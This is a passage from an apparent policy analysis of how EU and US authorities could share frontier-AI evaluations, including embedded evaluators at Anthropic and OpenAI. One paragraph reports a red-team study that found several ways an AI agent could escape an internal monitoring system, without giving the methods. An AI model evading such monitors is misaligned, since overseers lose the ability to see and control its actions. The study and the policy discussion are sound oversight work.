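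For frontier models, the two sides would first need comparable tests. An official in Brussels cannot interpret a score on the National Security Agency's secret benchmark without seeing the questions. The two sides would also need evaluators they both trust and rules on who may see the results. An agreement under Article 78 of the AI Act could supply those rules. Virkkunen told Axios that the Commission is working on its own plan for testing before release and for trusted partners' access, and is discussing it with the G7. If the Commission publishes the plan, American officials can at least see where their tests differ.

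The largest gap is on the American side, where CAISI cannot compel access or punish a false answer. The AI Office therefore could not rely on it as it might on another regulator. It is also unclear who would negotiate for the United States. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported tensions between the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, and the White House technology office. A federal law based on the draft Great American AI Act would give the EU a proper counterpart.

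Until then New York may be the best available partner. Its office can pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", which the law does not limit to American ones. The California and Illinois laws list only their own state's bodies and federal ones. Exchanging incident reports between New York and the EU would be much less than mutual recognition, and would probably annoy the federal government. But in the hospital case the AI Office would learn what New York knew by Saturday, and vice versa.

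### Could one evaluation serve both sides?

The companies have made this question more practical by letting outsiders work inside them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

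This kind of access can reveal things that a test of the finished product would miss. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR reported in October on three weeks of work by two researchers, one of its own and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's internal monitoring. Regulators in Brussels and Sacramento would want to know that, but neither had people inside OpenAI who could find it.

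Suppose a similar team spends two months inside Heron 2's developer. It tests the model for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and checks whether staff follow the company's framework. The developer could cite the tests in its model report to the AI Office, because the Code does not require evaluators to be European, but the team would need to add tests for manipulation to satisfy the Code. The check on the framework could support an Illinois audit if the team met the state's rules on independence and competence and signed a report in the required form. The US government would presumably still run its classified tests itself.

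So one visit could produce most of the evidence both authorities need, which would considerably reduce the demand on the few qualified evaluators. Each would still have to reach its own decision, since Illinois asks whether the company kept to its rules and the AI Office asks whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The bank comparison also makes the present arrangements look stronger than they are. A bank cannot choose its government examiners or negotiate what they may look at, and they report to an authority that can act on their findings. METR and the others have access by agreement and cannot order changes. The AI Office could reasonably use their findings as evidence, but it would be unwise to substitute them for its own evaluation when it had serious doubts. METR also works at both companies. If regulators on two continents relied on the same few people, a mistake in those people's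 method would mislead all the regulators.

A better version would let the authorities approve the evaluators, agree on a minimum set of tests and receive the full report directly, while the developer still paid. The Commission can already appoint its own experts, and the draft federal act would have the US government license auditors. If both sides approved some of the same organisations, one team could work for both. The developer would then have less control over what the team saw.
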